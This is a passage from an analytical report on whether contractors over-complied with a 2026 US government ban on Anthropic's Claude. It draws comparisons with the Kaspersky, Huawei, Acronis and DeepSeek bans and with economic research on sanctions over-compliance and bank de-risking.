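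The count of three government contractors doesn't show whether they did more than the government required. Lin wrote that they had ended their contracts with Anthropic "or were instructed to do so" by the agencies and officials that Anthropic was suing. A contractor that an agency told to leave was following its customer's instructions, while one that left on its own initiative and also gave up Claude in its commercial business would have been over-complying.

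Whether the J2 companies went further than the law required depends on how their engineers were using Claude. A company that took Claude out of a targeting program was doing what the law would soon require. A company whose engineers only stopped using Claude Code to write defense software gave up a use that the government's lawyers later told Lin was allowed under Section 3252, though Section 4713 might still have required them to stop. The companies decided about three weeks before the hearing and could not have known what the government would say there.

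## What do earlier procurement bans show?

Most of the evidence about Anthropic's customers covers the ten days after the Hegseth post, and almost none of those customers are identified. Earlier bans on technology suppliers can be studied over a longer period. In several cases, firms the rules didn't cover also cut ties, some of them before the rules existed. But every earlier target was a foreign company, which gave customers reasons to leave that don't apply to Anthropic.

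### Kaspersky

Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow company, makes antivirus software, which needs deep access to the computers it protects. US officials feared that the Russian government could exploit that access. On September 13, 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove the company's products. The order, which the federal civilian cybersecurity agency CISA publishes as *BOD 17-01*, gave agencies 30 days to find the software and 60 days to plan its removal, and told them to start removing it at 90 days.

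The Kaspersky order applied to civilian agencies, and to contractors only where they ran information systems for an agency. It exempted national security systems and did not address Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. Shops could still sell the software, and businesses could still use it on their own networks.

| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11 | The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, drops Kaspersky from its approved vendors |
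| By August | FBI officials privately urge companies to drop Kaspersky |
| September 8 | Best Buy confirms that it is pulling Kaspersky's products |
| September 13 | Homeland Security issues its removal order |
| After the order | Office Depot says it will stop selling the software |

Best Buy stopped selling Kaspersky software five days before the removal order, but about two months after the GSA decision, which Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* (2017) dates to July 11. Fortune's *Best Buy Drops This Popular Antivirus Software Because of Russia Hacking Fears* (2017) cites a newspaper's source as saying the retailer felt there were "too many unanswered questions". Congress was also investigating Kaspersky by then, so Best Buy was following a public change in the government's attitude.

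The FBI's campaign against Kaspersky had mixed results, CyberScoop reported. Companies that run industrial control systems were fairly cooperative, and several quietly signed deals with Kaspersky's competitors. These firms knew what the government wanted because officials had told them. Officials can widen a ban's reach this way without writing a rule.

Kaspersky lost far more business than the government order directly removed. Its software sales to the US government were less than $54,000, or about 0.03 percent of its US subsidiary's American sales, according to its legal complaint, as reported by The Express Tribune. Those figures imply total US sales of roughly $180 million, so a 5 percent fall would have cost about $9 million, more than 160 times its government sales.

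SecureWorld reported the losses that Kaspersky described in court:

| Compared with a year earlier | Third quarter of 2017 | Fourth quarter of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to businesses | Down 33% | Down 45% |
| US retail sales | Down 37% | Down 61% |

The third-quarter figures suggest that buyers began leaving before the order, which came 18 days before the quarter ended. If sales would otherwise have matched the previous year's and were spread evenly over the quarter, a complete halt on September 13 would have cut them by only about 20 percent. This estimate is more reliable for retail sales, since business customers often sign at the end of a quarter, but returned stock may have lowered the retail figure.

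Kaspersky had a reason to present its losses as large. It filed the figures while asking a judge to suspend the order, which it said had "an immediate and profound effect", according to The Washington Times (2018). A few months earlier, Dark Reading's *Kaspersky Expects US Sales to Decline in 2017* (2017) reported that the company expected US sales to fall by less than 10 percent in 2017. The court figures imply a fall of 20 to 25 percent, if sales in the first half were flat and the quarters were about equal. Kaspersky made its forecast before the fourth quarter was over, when it wanted to reassure its customers.

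Kaspersky also said that its net loss from returns between September and December rose nearly 2,300 percent from a year earlier, and that some people returning its products cited the government's decision. Many of these customers were probably home users worried about spying. Home users had no contracts to protect, so their returns were not over-compliance.

Federal agencies moved quickly too. Kaspersky Lab objected in its *Complaint* (2017) that many agencies had finished removing its software by the 90-day mark, when they were only supposed to start. Homeland Security official Christopher Krebs told reporters in December that "for the most part, we're closed out". Kaspersky had sent its written response to the order in November, so some agencies may have removed the software before the government had considered that response.

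In 2024 the Commerce Department imposed a much wider ban, barring Kaspersky from selling antivirus and cybersecurity products in the United States. Firms that dropped Kaspersky in 2017 had correctly guessed the direction of policy, but they gave up nearly seven years of lawful use.

### Huawei, ZTE and Section 889

Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act, which became law in August 2018, targets five Chinese makers of telecommunications and surveillance equipment. The best known are Huawei and ZTE. The section contains two bans, and both apply when the equipment is a substantial or essential part of a system, or critical technology within it.

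Part A, which took effect in August 2019, bars agencies from buying equipment or services that depend on the listed companies' products. Part B took effect a year later and also bars agencies from signing, extending or renewing a contract with a firm that uses the equipment, even if the firm uses it only for private customers.

Part A passes down to all subcontractors, but Part B does not. The Federal Register notice *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Federal Acquisition Circular 2020–08; Introduction* (2020), which put Part B into the contracting rules, explains that this is because an agency contracts only with the prime contractor. If a cleaning company with a federal contract has Huawei network equipment in a warehouse that serves only its private customers, it must replace the equipment or give up federal contracts, unless it gets a waiver. Its subcontractor can keep similar equipment,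 as long as the equipment plays no part in what the subcontractor supplies to the government.

Part B still gave prime contractors a reason to question their suppliers, because a prime that uses a supplier's service may be using the Chinese equipment behind it. The notice told primes to examine such relationships. Officials were also considering extending Part B to a contractor's American parents, subsidiaries and affiliates, so a firm whose sister company used Huawei had reason to act early.

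The government estimated that the Part B rule would cost the public at least $12 billion in the first year and at least $2.4 billion in each later year. It counted 387,967 registered vendors that would have to learn the rule, and an average of 102,792 firms winning federal contracts each year. About three-quarters of both groups were small businesses.

About $11 billion of the $12 billion first-year estimate was the cost of having every bidder fill in a form. Officials assumed that each firm would spend three hours on each award, at $94.76 an hour, and that the average firm won 378 awards a year, which comes to about $107,000 per firm. They could not estimate the cost of removing and replacing the equipment because they had almost no data on where it was. The paperwork estimate supports what the trade associations told Judge Lin about the burden of certifying, contract by contract, that nobody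 had used Claude.

The government soon reduced the paperwork by letting contractors answer the question once a year from October 2020, according to *Section 889 Second Interim Rule to Require Annual Part B Compliance Certification* (2020), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The 2026 demands about Claude had no central form, which helps explain why contractors received several versions of the question.

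JD Supra's *Updated FAR Clause Expands Ban* described the rule as giving contractors a "stark choice" between ending their use of the equipment and ending their sales to the government. Officials expected some to stop selling, particularly commercial firms for which the government is a small customer. If a firm values the banned product more than its federal work, it can respond to a wide ban by giving up the federal work and keeping the vendor.

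Some organizations cut ties with Huawei before Part B existed, or in ways it never required. In January 2018 AT&T dropped a plan to sell a Huawei phone, and that March Best Buy stopped ordering the company's phones, both before Congress passed Section 889. In April 2019 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said it would not start or renew any projects with Huawei or ZTE. Section 889 restricts equipment, not research funding. MIT cited federal investigations into possible sanctions violations by the two companies, so its decision is weak evidence of the procurement ban's effect.

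Morrison Foerster (2020), a law firm, described Part B of Section 889 as the subject of "much apprehension and speculation" from August 2018, two years before it took effect. A contractor that removed Huawei equipment in 2019 was complying early, since by August 2020 the law required removal even in its commercial business. Federal contractors that cut ties after Section 889 were therefore mostly complying with the law, although from outside their exits look much like a company-wide ban on Claude.

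### Acronis and the first FASCSA order

Acronis is a Swiss company that sells backup and cybersecurity software. In September 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the first FASCSA order, which excludes Acronis and its affiliates. According to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), the order took effect on July 11 and has no end date. It covers the intelligence agencies, the contractors that support them, and systems that hold a category of highly classified intelligence.

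The GSA extended the effects of the order, which concerned intelligence work, to agencies that do none. According to Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025), the order was published on September 15, and the GSA responded on September 18. It took Acronis out of its online catalog, which agencies across the government use, and said it would remove the company's products from its government-wide supply contracts. It also told the firms holding those contracts to make sure they did not use Acronis in performing them.

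The GSA may simply have been following its usual procedure. According to GSA guidance, its catalog automatically hides products from Kaspersky, from the Section 889 companies and from any company under a FASCSA order. This would hide a company's products even if the order covered only some agencies. Other agencies could also choose to adopt the Acronis order, and according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), contractors could not supply Acronis products to agencies that had done so.

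A binding rule for civilian agencies came more than ten months after the GSA acted. The Department of Homeland Security signed a second order on July 31, 2026, but did not publish the notice until October 30. According to Wiley's *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies*, agencies have 180 days from the signing, until late January 2027, to remove the software. The 60-day period for requesting an exception ended before DHS published the notice. The order also covers Acronis products bought through resellers.

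For contractors, the second order applies to new civilian contracts, and to existing ones only if the government modifies them. Federal News Network's *DHS bans Swiss cyber firm from federal systems* (2026) reported that the order also revealed one of the government's concerns, that Acronis's tools have privileged access to the systems they protect, much like Kaspersky's. According to DiMolfetta (2026), the government had been examining Acronis's Russian ties through several administrations.

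Little public evidence shows that private customers dropped Acronis because of either order. Customers rarely announce a change of backup software, so some may have left quietly. Acronis also attracted far less publicity than Kaspersky or Anthropic, and no cabinet secretary told contractors to end all business with it. A formal exclusion on its own may not lead many outside firms to leave.

### DeepSeek

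Section 1532 of the 2026 defense authorization act, which Congress passed in December 2025, gave the Defense Department 30 days to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The text, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, also bars contractors from using that AI "with respect to the performance of a contract with the Department". The ban extends to successor models, to AI from firms owned, funded or supported by DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High Flyer, and to AI from firms in which High Flyer holds at least 20 percent.

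The law treats other Chinese models differently, requiring the secretary only to consider guidance against AI from companies with certain ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Contractors can use Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in defense work unless the secretary issues that guidance or another rule forbids it. They can use DeepSeek itself in their civilian business.

Several professional summaries described the ban more broadly. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) said the section prohibits the Pentagon and its contractors from using AI domiciled in the four countries. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) included companies from those countries in its definition of banned AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* also listed systems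 from covered nations alongside DeepSeek's.

A contractor that relied on any of these summaries would probably drop every Chinese model, believing that the law required it. To outsiders this would look like caution, but the contractor would be acting on a mistake about the law, not fear of punishment. A ban can therefore widen before any prime contractor rewrites it. Freshfields also advised even distant subcontractors to expect demands for certification, backed by the False Claims Act.

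No public count shows how many contractors dropped Qwen or other Chinese models along with DeepSeek. Some companies had restricted DeepSeek well before the act. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee in May 2025, seven months before Congress acted, that the company did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app, partly because the app stores data in China. Microsoft still offered customers a DeepSeek model on its own cloud, where the data did not go to DeepSeek, so it was separating uses by security risk. It made a similar separation in 2026 when it kept Claude for non-defense work, but this time it drew the line according to the legal reach of the designation.

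### The list of Chinese military companies

Section 1260H of the 2021 defense authorization act requires the Defense Department to publish a list of Chinese military companies that operate in the United States. According to a 2024 note on JD Supra, listing had no legal effect of its own apart from contracting bans due to start in June 2026. American firms could keep trading with a listed company unless another restriction applied.

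Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* says that for years the market largely saw the 1260H list as "a naming-and-shaming exercise" and a risk to reputation. This is a general impression rather than a measurement, but it suggests that a security label alone does not make most firms cut ties.

The consequences of being listed grew as Congress attached other rules to the list. From June 30, 2026, the Defense Department cannot sign or renew contracts with listed companies or firms they control. Mondaq's *US Department of War Expands Section 1260H List* counted 188 listed companies and noted that the list still does not prohibit Americans from dealing with them. The department can also list a company that owns at least half of a Chinese military company, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms*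 (2026). Section 1532 uses the same list to help define which companies' AI the secretary's guidance can cover.

One of the new rules puts pressure on lobbying firms, which may have no defense contracts themselves. Since June 30, the department cannot contract with a company that employs an outside lobbyist who also lobbies for a listed company, as Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026) explains. Lobbyists can still represent listed companies, but those that do will lose their defense clients.

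ClearanceJobs reported that several Washington lobbying firms have cut ties with Alibaba, which sued the Pentagon over its listing. The firms probably had defense clients to protect, since most large lobbying firms do. If they left before June 30, they were preparing for a rule with a known start date, which was safer than guessing, as Kindo did, how far the government would go against Anthropic. Either way, the threat to their other business had more effect than the listing alone.

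### What carries over to an American AI vendor

Early exits from Anthropic are unsurprising given the earlier bans. Best Buy dropped Kaspersky before the removal order, and AT&T dropped Huawei's phone before Section 889. Both were resellers with many alternatives, so they gave up little. Microsoft and Google are resellers too, but Claude is worth far more to them than those products were to Best Buy and AT&T, and they kept it.

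The earlier bans also show that intermediaries can widen a restriction. The GSA widened the Acronis order in its catalog, and law firms widened the DeepSeek ban in their summaries. Prime contractors did much the same to the Claude ban in their questionnaires. This mechanism doesn't depend on the vendor's country of origin.

The table compares the features that make the earlier cases a poor guide to Anthropic.

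| Target | Home country | Can a firm find the product? | Did a binding rule reach commercial use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | Russia | Usually, as an installed program | Not until the 2024 sales ban |
| Huawei and ZTE | China | Usually, as equipment | Yes, for prime contractors under Part B |
| Acronis | Switzerland | Usually, as an installed program | No |
| DeepSeek | China | Not always, because developers can build it into other software | No |
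| Listed Chinese military companies | China | Depends on the product | No general ban |
| Anthropic | United States | Often not, when engineers have used Claude to write code | No, only the Hegseth post, which exceeded his authority |

Foreign ownership is the most important difference between the Kaspersky and Anthropic cases. A bank that dropped Kaspersky in 2017 may have concluded that Moscow could read its files, which is a sensible reason to switch software regardless of procurement rules. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than comparable AI models. If the same share of customers left Anthropic as left Kaspersky, fear of the government would have to explain far more of the departures.

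The earlier products were also easier to trace. A contractor under Section 889 could sign its statement after a reasonable inquiry into its own records, and agencies removing Kaspersky had to report the number of affected computers. Nobody can count the lines of code that Claude wrote in a large program with the same confidence, so a secret violation is harder to detect.

Anthropic also had more public sympathy than Kaspersky. Kaspersky's customers returned its software and cited the government's decision. Trade associations and employees of other AI companies supported Anthropic in court, and some buyers may have liked it more for refusing the department's terms. Sympathy probably affects sales most among customers with no government work, who made up nearly all of Kaspersky's market. Kaspersky's 61 percent fall in retail sales is therefore a particularly poor guide to Anthropic's losses,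 and its 45 percent fall in business sales probably overstates them too.

Section 889 is also misleading because its Part B extended the restrictions on Huawei to a contractor's commercial business, and no statute does that for Claude. Some contractors may still have treated Anthropic the same way out of habit, particularly if they had company-wide Section 889 questionnaires on file.

The earlier bans usually expanded. The Kaspersky order led to a national sales ban, the Acronis order spread from intelligence agencies to civilian ones, and the list of Chinese companies gained legal force. The ban on Anthropic had instead narrowed by December 2026, because Judge Lin had set aside both the post and the Section 3252 designation. A contractor that relied on the earlier cases in February would have expected it to widen.

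## What does research on economic sanctions measure?

No public register shows which contractors use which software, so the evidence on procurement bans comes mostly from company statements and court filings. Economists who study sanctions have better data. Customs offices record shipments and central banks record payments, often day by day, so a researcher can check whether lawful business fell along with forbidden business. Most sanctions research instead measures the total loss of trade, much of which the law required.

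### How a listing binds banks and firms

Most current US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces them. The law professor Pierre-Hugues Verdier explains in *Sanctions Overcompliance* that these sanctions bar Americans and anyone in the United States from some or nearly all dealings with a listed foreign person. Large banks do much of the work by checking wire transfers against the lists and blocking prohibited payments.

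Verdier says a firm over-complies when it gives up an otherwise desirable dealing "beyond what is legally mandated". A firm can do this by widening what the rule forbids, whom it targets or who must obey it. The table matches Verdier's examples with uses of Claude.

| What the firm widens | Example from sanctions | Equivalent with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The dealings | A US bank ends all business with a Russian bank, although the sanctions only forbid it to keep certain accounts for that bank | A contractor removes Claude from its human resources office as well as its weapons software |
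| The targets | A US bank drops a Russian bank because one of its executives is on the list | A contractor drops a software supplier because the supplier's engineers use Claude |
| Who must obey | A European bank drops a Russian company that only the United States has listed | A firm with no defense work stops using Claude |

Verdier gives six causes. Three resemble what contractors faced over Claude: unclear rules, fear that the rules will expand, and the cost of checking each transaction. The other three are uncertain enforcement, overlapping national rules, and concern for reputation.

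Uncertain enforcement can punish firms for trying to follow the rules exactly. Many foreign banks once deleted details identifying sanctioned parties from payment messages sent to American banks. They argued that they had already checked the payments and only wanted to avoid needless delays. US authorities treated the deletions as evasion, and many of the banks paid large fines. A firm can also be liable for a violation it doesn't know about. The Commerce Department fined FedEx for delivering packages containing controlled goods, although the company said it didn't know what was in them, and the D.C. Circuit accepted the department's view that ignorance was no defense.

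Firms subject to several countries' rules have an incentive to follow the strictest. Under US secondary sanctions, foreign companies that the basic ban doesn't cover can still lose American business or government opportunities. The European Union forbids its companies to comply with certain US sanctions, so a company that leaves Iran or Cuba because of them may cite money-laundering risk or its reputation instead. Researchers therefore cannot rely on the reasons companies give for leaving.

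A company can also leave a market solely to protect its reputation. More than 1,200 companies left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, though many were not legally required to. Verdier counts these exits as over-compliance but adds that some firms would have left even without sanctions. Exits that would have happened anyway should not be counted in a listing's actual reach.

Verdier argues that firms can't keep every permitted dealing and drop only the forbidden ones, and that critics of over-compliance are wrong to expect them to. A firm may hire lawyers or ask OFAC for guidance on a valuable deal, but for the rest it has to use crude signs of risk, such as the customer's nationality. Officials also have a reason to leave the rules vague, because evaders can learn from a precise rule what they can get away with. Verdier therefore doubts that there is too much over-compliance now, except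 where it harms third parties, such as people who need food or medicine.

The point about evasion applies much less to Claude. Russia and Iran use state resources to get around sanctions, but no one has a comparable reason to smuggle Claude into a weapons program. So the Defense Department could publish a list of permitted uses without helping an enemy.

### What a clean test would compare

A clean test of over-compliance compares only permitted dealings before and after a listing. It also needs a comparison group, because some of those dealings would have ended anyway.

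Suppose a vendor has 200 contracts, and a listing forbids 100 of them. A year later 70 contracts remain, all of them permitted. A researcher who sees only the totals will report a fall of 65 percent, but the law required 100 of the 130 lost contracts to end. Only the other 30 can be over-compliance. If similar vendors lost 10 percent of their contracts that year, about 10 of the 30 would have ended anyway, which leaves about 20 that can be over-compliance.

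The "before" period has to end before the first public warning. Otherwise, firms that leave early lower the baseline, and the result leaves out their over-compliance. The researcher also has to check whether business ended or only moved to another office. Comparing contracts kept is safer than comparing sales, because if 20 customers move from the listed vendor to a rival in the comparison group, a sales comparison counts the move twice, once as a loss and once as a gain.

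### Trade that fell while it was legal

The study closest to this test, *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025), matches customs records on Russian imports with the sanctions that nine governments and authorities, including the US and the EU, imposed up to December 2023. Western governments imposed most of their trade sanctions within two months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They promised more if the war went on, but didn't name the products. The study concentrates on sanctions that took effect after April 2022, which traders had time to anticipate.

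The study tracks each country's exports of each narrowly defined product. Its method removes the effects of changes in Russian demand for a product, and of boycotts and payment problems that affected all of a country's exports equally. The baseline is trade before March 2022, and the study found no sign that trade in the products governments later sanctioned was already falling before then.

Compared with other trade, shipments that governments later sanctioned fell by an average of 34 percent while they were still legal. After the sanctions took effect, they were 47 percent below the starting point. Direct imports fell before the bans even though Russian buyers could have stocked up. Imports of the same products from countries friendly to Russia rose over that period, so some of the fall probably came from Russian buyers changing suppliers, not only from Western exporters pulling out.

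Egorov and colleagues then looked at trade that no government ever banned but that looked likely to be banned. If the United States had banned a product and Japan had not, for example, an exporter in Japan could expect a Japanese ban. This trade also fell, though by a smaller percentage than the trade that governments eventually banned. Because there was much more of it, it made up two-thirds of the nearly $36 billion in imports that Russia lost in 2022 and 2023 because of the later sanctions.

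This is the best evidence that a threat alone can reduce lawful business. But the two-to-one ratio leaves out the first two months of sanctions, which covered nearly 87 percent of the banned combinations of product and country. Some of the trade counted as legal may also have been illegal for particular exporters, because American export controls can bind foreign firms that use American components.

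The early drop in trade was larger for the 2023 sanctions than for the 2022 ones, while the drop in trade that was never banned shrank over time. Both changes fit the paper's explanation that traders got better at predicting which products would be sanctioned next. If that is right, over-compliance should shrink as firms learn how a government behaves.

Payments can react even faster. Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch (2022), in *The effects of sanctions on Russian banks in TARGET2 transactions data*, compared sanctioned and unsanctioned Russian banks in the euro area's payment system. The EU's 2014 measures mainly stopped Europeans from dealing in new securities from a few Russian banks, and did not directly restrict payments. Payments to the sanctioned banks still fell by 67 percent, and payments from them by 58 percent. Some of the lost payments were presumably for the banned securities, and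 others may have moved to different payment systems, so the figures are an upper limit on over-compliance.

In 2022 the EU cut several Russian banks off from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment instructions. Payments fell by about 99 percent in the few days between the announcement and the cutoff. Banks that stopped during those days were preparing for a rule they knew was coming, so the drop is weak evidence of how firms react to a vague threat.

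*Smart or Smash?* (Besedes, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2022) found that financial sanctions reduced trade in goods only when governments also restricted exports of specific goods. Early reactions were strong for financial assets but weak for goods and services. The Russian customs study may have found much larger effects on goods because further sanctions were openly promised in 2022. Most sanctions come without such a promise, but the Hegseth post also made an explicit threat.

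### Customers who were not on the list

A study of American technology suppliers comes closest to a contractor's position. The Commerce Department keeps lists of foreign firms that Americans need a license to supply with certain goods, and it usually refuses the license. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) used a commercial database of business relationships to track what suppliers did after a Chinese customer joined a list. They compared these suppliers with others of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China, from three years before the listing to three years after.

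The suppliers ended more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, an increase of 50 to 75 percent compared with similar suppliers. They also formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new relationships in China. The paper suggests that the first listing led suppliers to expect more listings, and that they feared an unlisted customer would pass their products on to a listed one. That fear has a legal basis, because an exporter can be liable for what its customer re-exports. Some of these exits were therefore prudent, even though no rule required them.

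The database relies largely on public sources, such as company filings and press releases, so a supplier that kept a Chinese customer but stopped mentioning it could look like one that had left. The database also doesn't record which side ended a relationship, and some Chinese customers may have left to look for safer suppliers.

The suppliers did not make up for the lost customers within three years, at home or in friendly countries. Their share prices fell by about 2.5 percent after the listings, an estimated loss of $130 billion in total. Some of that loss came from losing sales that the law forbade, so the total overstates the cost of over-compliance.

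An often-cited estimate of sanctions costs has a similar problem, because it mixes required and voluntary losses. *Friendly fire* (Crozet and Hinz, 2020) estimated that the 2014 dispute with Russia cost Western countries $42 billion in exports, most of it in products that Russia's own retaliation did not target. Western restrictions may still have covered some of those products. Crozet and Hinz blamed the greater risk of doing business with Russia, and an earlier draft pointed to disrupted trade finance. An exporter who can't find a bank to finance a lawful shipment loses the sale because of the bank's caution, just as a subcontractor may drop Claude because of its customer's form.

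### Why German banks reacted differently abroad

German banks must report their foreign business to the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, every month. Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch (2018), in *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses*, used these reports to study eleven rounds of financial sanctions between 2002 and 2015. They compared banks in Germany with their groups' foreign branches and subsidiaries. They also compared members of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering, with countries outside it.

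| Location of the German-owned bank | Change in its positions in sanctioned countries |
|---|---|
| Germany | Down 38% |
| Abroad, on average | No clear change |
| Any task force member, including Germany | Down 27% |
| Outside the task force | Up 66% |
| Countries the task force called non-cooperative | Up 126% |

In the published version, Efing and colleagues (2023) put the fall in Germany at about 37 percent.

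The study attributes the differences to cost and risk. Sanctions of this kind usually target a few people and companies, so most lending to the country stays legal, but a bank has to check each borrower. *Financial sanctions*, the researchers' summary for general readers in The Conversation, notes that staff are expensive in Germany and that strict data protection laws make the checks harder. In countries with weaker enforcement, the checks may cost less and the risk of a lawsuit may be lower. A banking group can then move its lawful business to a branch where it is still worth doing.

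The law also differs by country, and Efing and colleagues acknowledge that some host countries had not imposed the sanctions. EU sanctions cover foreign branches of EU companies, so the law explains less of the difference for branches than for separately incorporated subsidiaries. The branches and subsidiaries outside the task force held only 2.6 percent of what German banks' foreign affiliates owned in sanctioned countries, so their large percentage increases involved little money.

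These results don't isolate over-compliance, because the reports give each bank's total for a country without naming the borrowers. The 38 percent therefore includes loans to sanctioned people that banks had to stop, and the growth abroad could be lawful lending, evasion or both. The study does support the idea that the cost of checking matters, since banks in the same group reacted differently depending on where they were.

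### Rare, large penalties

OFAC punishes few companies. It announced 17 enforcement actions in 2023 and 12 in 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Sanctions Enforcement*. Total penalties fell from $1.5 billion in 2023 to about $49 million in 2024. Corporate Compliance Insights counted 14 public actions in 2025.

The political scientists Early and Preble call the approach OFAC adopted under President Obama "whale hunting". The office imposed a few huge penalties, mostly on foreign banks such as Credit Suisse, ING and BNP Paribas, instead of fining many small offenders. In War on the Rocks, they describe such banks as ideal targets because they committed many violations, depended on the US financial system and could afford to pay.

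Early and Preble explain the effect on other firms with two mental shortcuts, which *Enforcing economic sanctions by tarnishing corporate reputations* also uses in its theory. Availability bias is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A compliance officer who remembers that BNP Paribas forfeited almost $9 billion may think such penalties are common. Probability neglect is reacting to how bad an outcome would be and ignoring how unlikely it is. In the earlier decision model, a firm using either shortcut would act as if p, the chance of punishment, were higher than it is.

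The theory fits how firms talk about sanctions, and *How the U.S. Secures Broad Compliance with Little Action* (Olson, 2026) argues that pursuing highly visible firms deters more violations per case. But the evidence that smaller firms react this way is indirect. A rational firm would also be very cautious if a penalty could bankrupt it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to check whether firms become more cautious after a famous penalty even when the actual chance of punishment has not changed.

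*Sanctions, reputational losses and salience* (Berkowitz, Lezama and Nackley, 2026) measures how investors reacted to 74 OFAC penalties on listed financial companies between 2003 and 2023. Each announcement was a surprise because OFAC publishes a case only after it is closed. When many Americans had recently searched Google for "OFAC", companies with above-median penalties lost market value beyond the fine itself. This extra loss was about 1.9 times the fine within two trading days on either side of the announcement and 6.2 times within nine. When few people had searched, there was no measurable extra loss.

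This supports the idea that public attention makes a penalty more frightening, and fits less well with the idea that size alone does. The three largest penalties, on Lloyds, ING and HSBC, came when public interest was low, and adding them to the sample did not change the result for quiet periods. The sample is small, and the study measures investors' reactions, not whether other banks turned away lawful customers.

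Berkowitz and colleagues also compare fines with spending on compliance. In 2022, the average US financial company spent about $11.1 million on compliance, while the average OFAC fine on a financial company was $3.3 million. OFAC fined only ten such companies that year, and those fines divided equally among more than 4,000 banks would come to about $8,000 each. The spending is far more than the fines alone would justify, but it isn't all due to fear of OFAC, because it also covers money-laundering rules that other agencies enforce.

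### Official reassurance and what happens after delisting

Governments have tried to reassure firms about lawful business, and the best-documented efforts concern humanitarian aid. In December 2022, OFAC issued general licenses to help aid groups work in sanctioned countries. These licenses permit a whole class of transactions without individual applications. OFAC also told banks that they could rely on the information they normally collect, unless they had reason to know that a payment fell outside a license.

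A few months after the licenses came out, Verdier predicted that these measures would have a limited effect, because a license allows a bank to process a payment but doesn't require it to. Many aid payments are so small that even modest checks make them unprofitable, and Verdier suggested that the government might have to subsidize the checks.

A comfort letter is more specific. An official tells a company in writing that the agency does not object to a particular transaction. The letter can remove doubt about the rule, but it usually doesn't bind prosecutors or a later government, and it doesn't reduce the bank's costs or the risk to its reputation. Published measurements of its effect are scarce.

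General assurances can achieve little, as the case of Iran shows. In January 2016, under the nuclear agreement, the United States lifted most of the sanctions that threatened foreign companies for doing business with Iran. That May, Secretary of State John Kerry told European bankers that they could do lawful business there. HSBC's chief legal officer, Stuart Levey, a former Treasury official, replied publicly that the bank did not intend to do any. HSBC had settled a US criminal case in 2012 by promising, as Verdier notes, to check payments against OFAC's lists in every country and currency, which went further than the sanctions themselves. European refiners, who had more to gain, soon went back to buying Iranian oil. The United States reimposed its sanctions in 2018, so the banks that stayed out had judged the risk correctly.

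There is little evidence on recovery after delisting. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) reports that companies regularly keep their restrictions after governments lift sanctions, but it cites earlier work and gives no figures. The claim is plausible, because a firm that has replaced a supplier would have to pay to switch back, and a compliance officer gains little by removing a name from an internal blocklist.

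Crosignani and colleagues recorded when Chinese firms left the export control lists as well as when they joined, so researchers could use the same data and method to test whether American suppliers returned. Syria offers another test, since the United States lifted its comprehensive sanctions there in 2025.

### What carries over to procurement

The finding most likely to apply to Claude is that firms act in anticipation of wider measures. In both cases, officials threatened such measures without saying exactly what they would cover, and firms had other suppliers to choose from. The percentages don't apply to Claude, because Russia was at war and its trade faced many other obstacles. If firms also learn to predict the government, they should have over-complied less after March, when a court blocked the broadest measures against Anthropic.

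The German results suggest that a contractor with a separate civilian subsidiary will keep Claude there more often than one whose divisions share software and staff, unless its customers ask about the whole group.

Of the reasons firms cut ties under sanctions, reputation probably applies least to Anthropic's case. Firms that left Russia were leaving a country that much of the world condemned, while Anthropic had considerable public support. A company that left Anthropic to protect its image was more likely worried about the administration's opinion than its customers'.

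Secondary sanctions are the closest match to the Hegseth post, because both threaten firms with lost business for dealings that the basic rule doesn't forbid. But foreign companies can see whom the US government has listed for such dealings, and a bank can estimate its own risk from the fines that OFAC publishes with reasons. A contractor can't count the contracts that the Defense Department declined to renew because someone used Claude. Contractors therefore have fewer examples to remember, which should weaken availability bias, and the most vivid example in 2026 was Anthropic itself. Probability neglect can occur without examples of punished contractors, because losing all defense work is easy to imagine.

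A regulator's reassurance also protects a company less when the regulator is its customer. OFAC does not buy banks' services, so it cannot license a payment and then withhold a contract from the bank that made it. The Defense Department can confirm that a contractor may use Claude in its civilian business and still give the next contract to a rival without mentioning Claude.

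## What does bank de-risking show?

Sanctions lists name the customers a bank must refuse, but under money-laundering rules a bank has to work out for itself which customers might be criminals. For some kinds of customer, banks stop trying and close all the accounts, which bankers and officials call de-risking. In *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking* (2023), Rosenberg, then a US Treasury official, described it as cutting off broad categories of customers "rather than analyzing and managing the risk of those customers". Contractors face a similar choice when sorting permitted uses of Claude from forbidden ones costs more than giving up Claude.

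### Why banks drop whole classes

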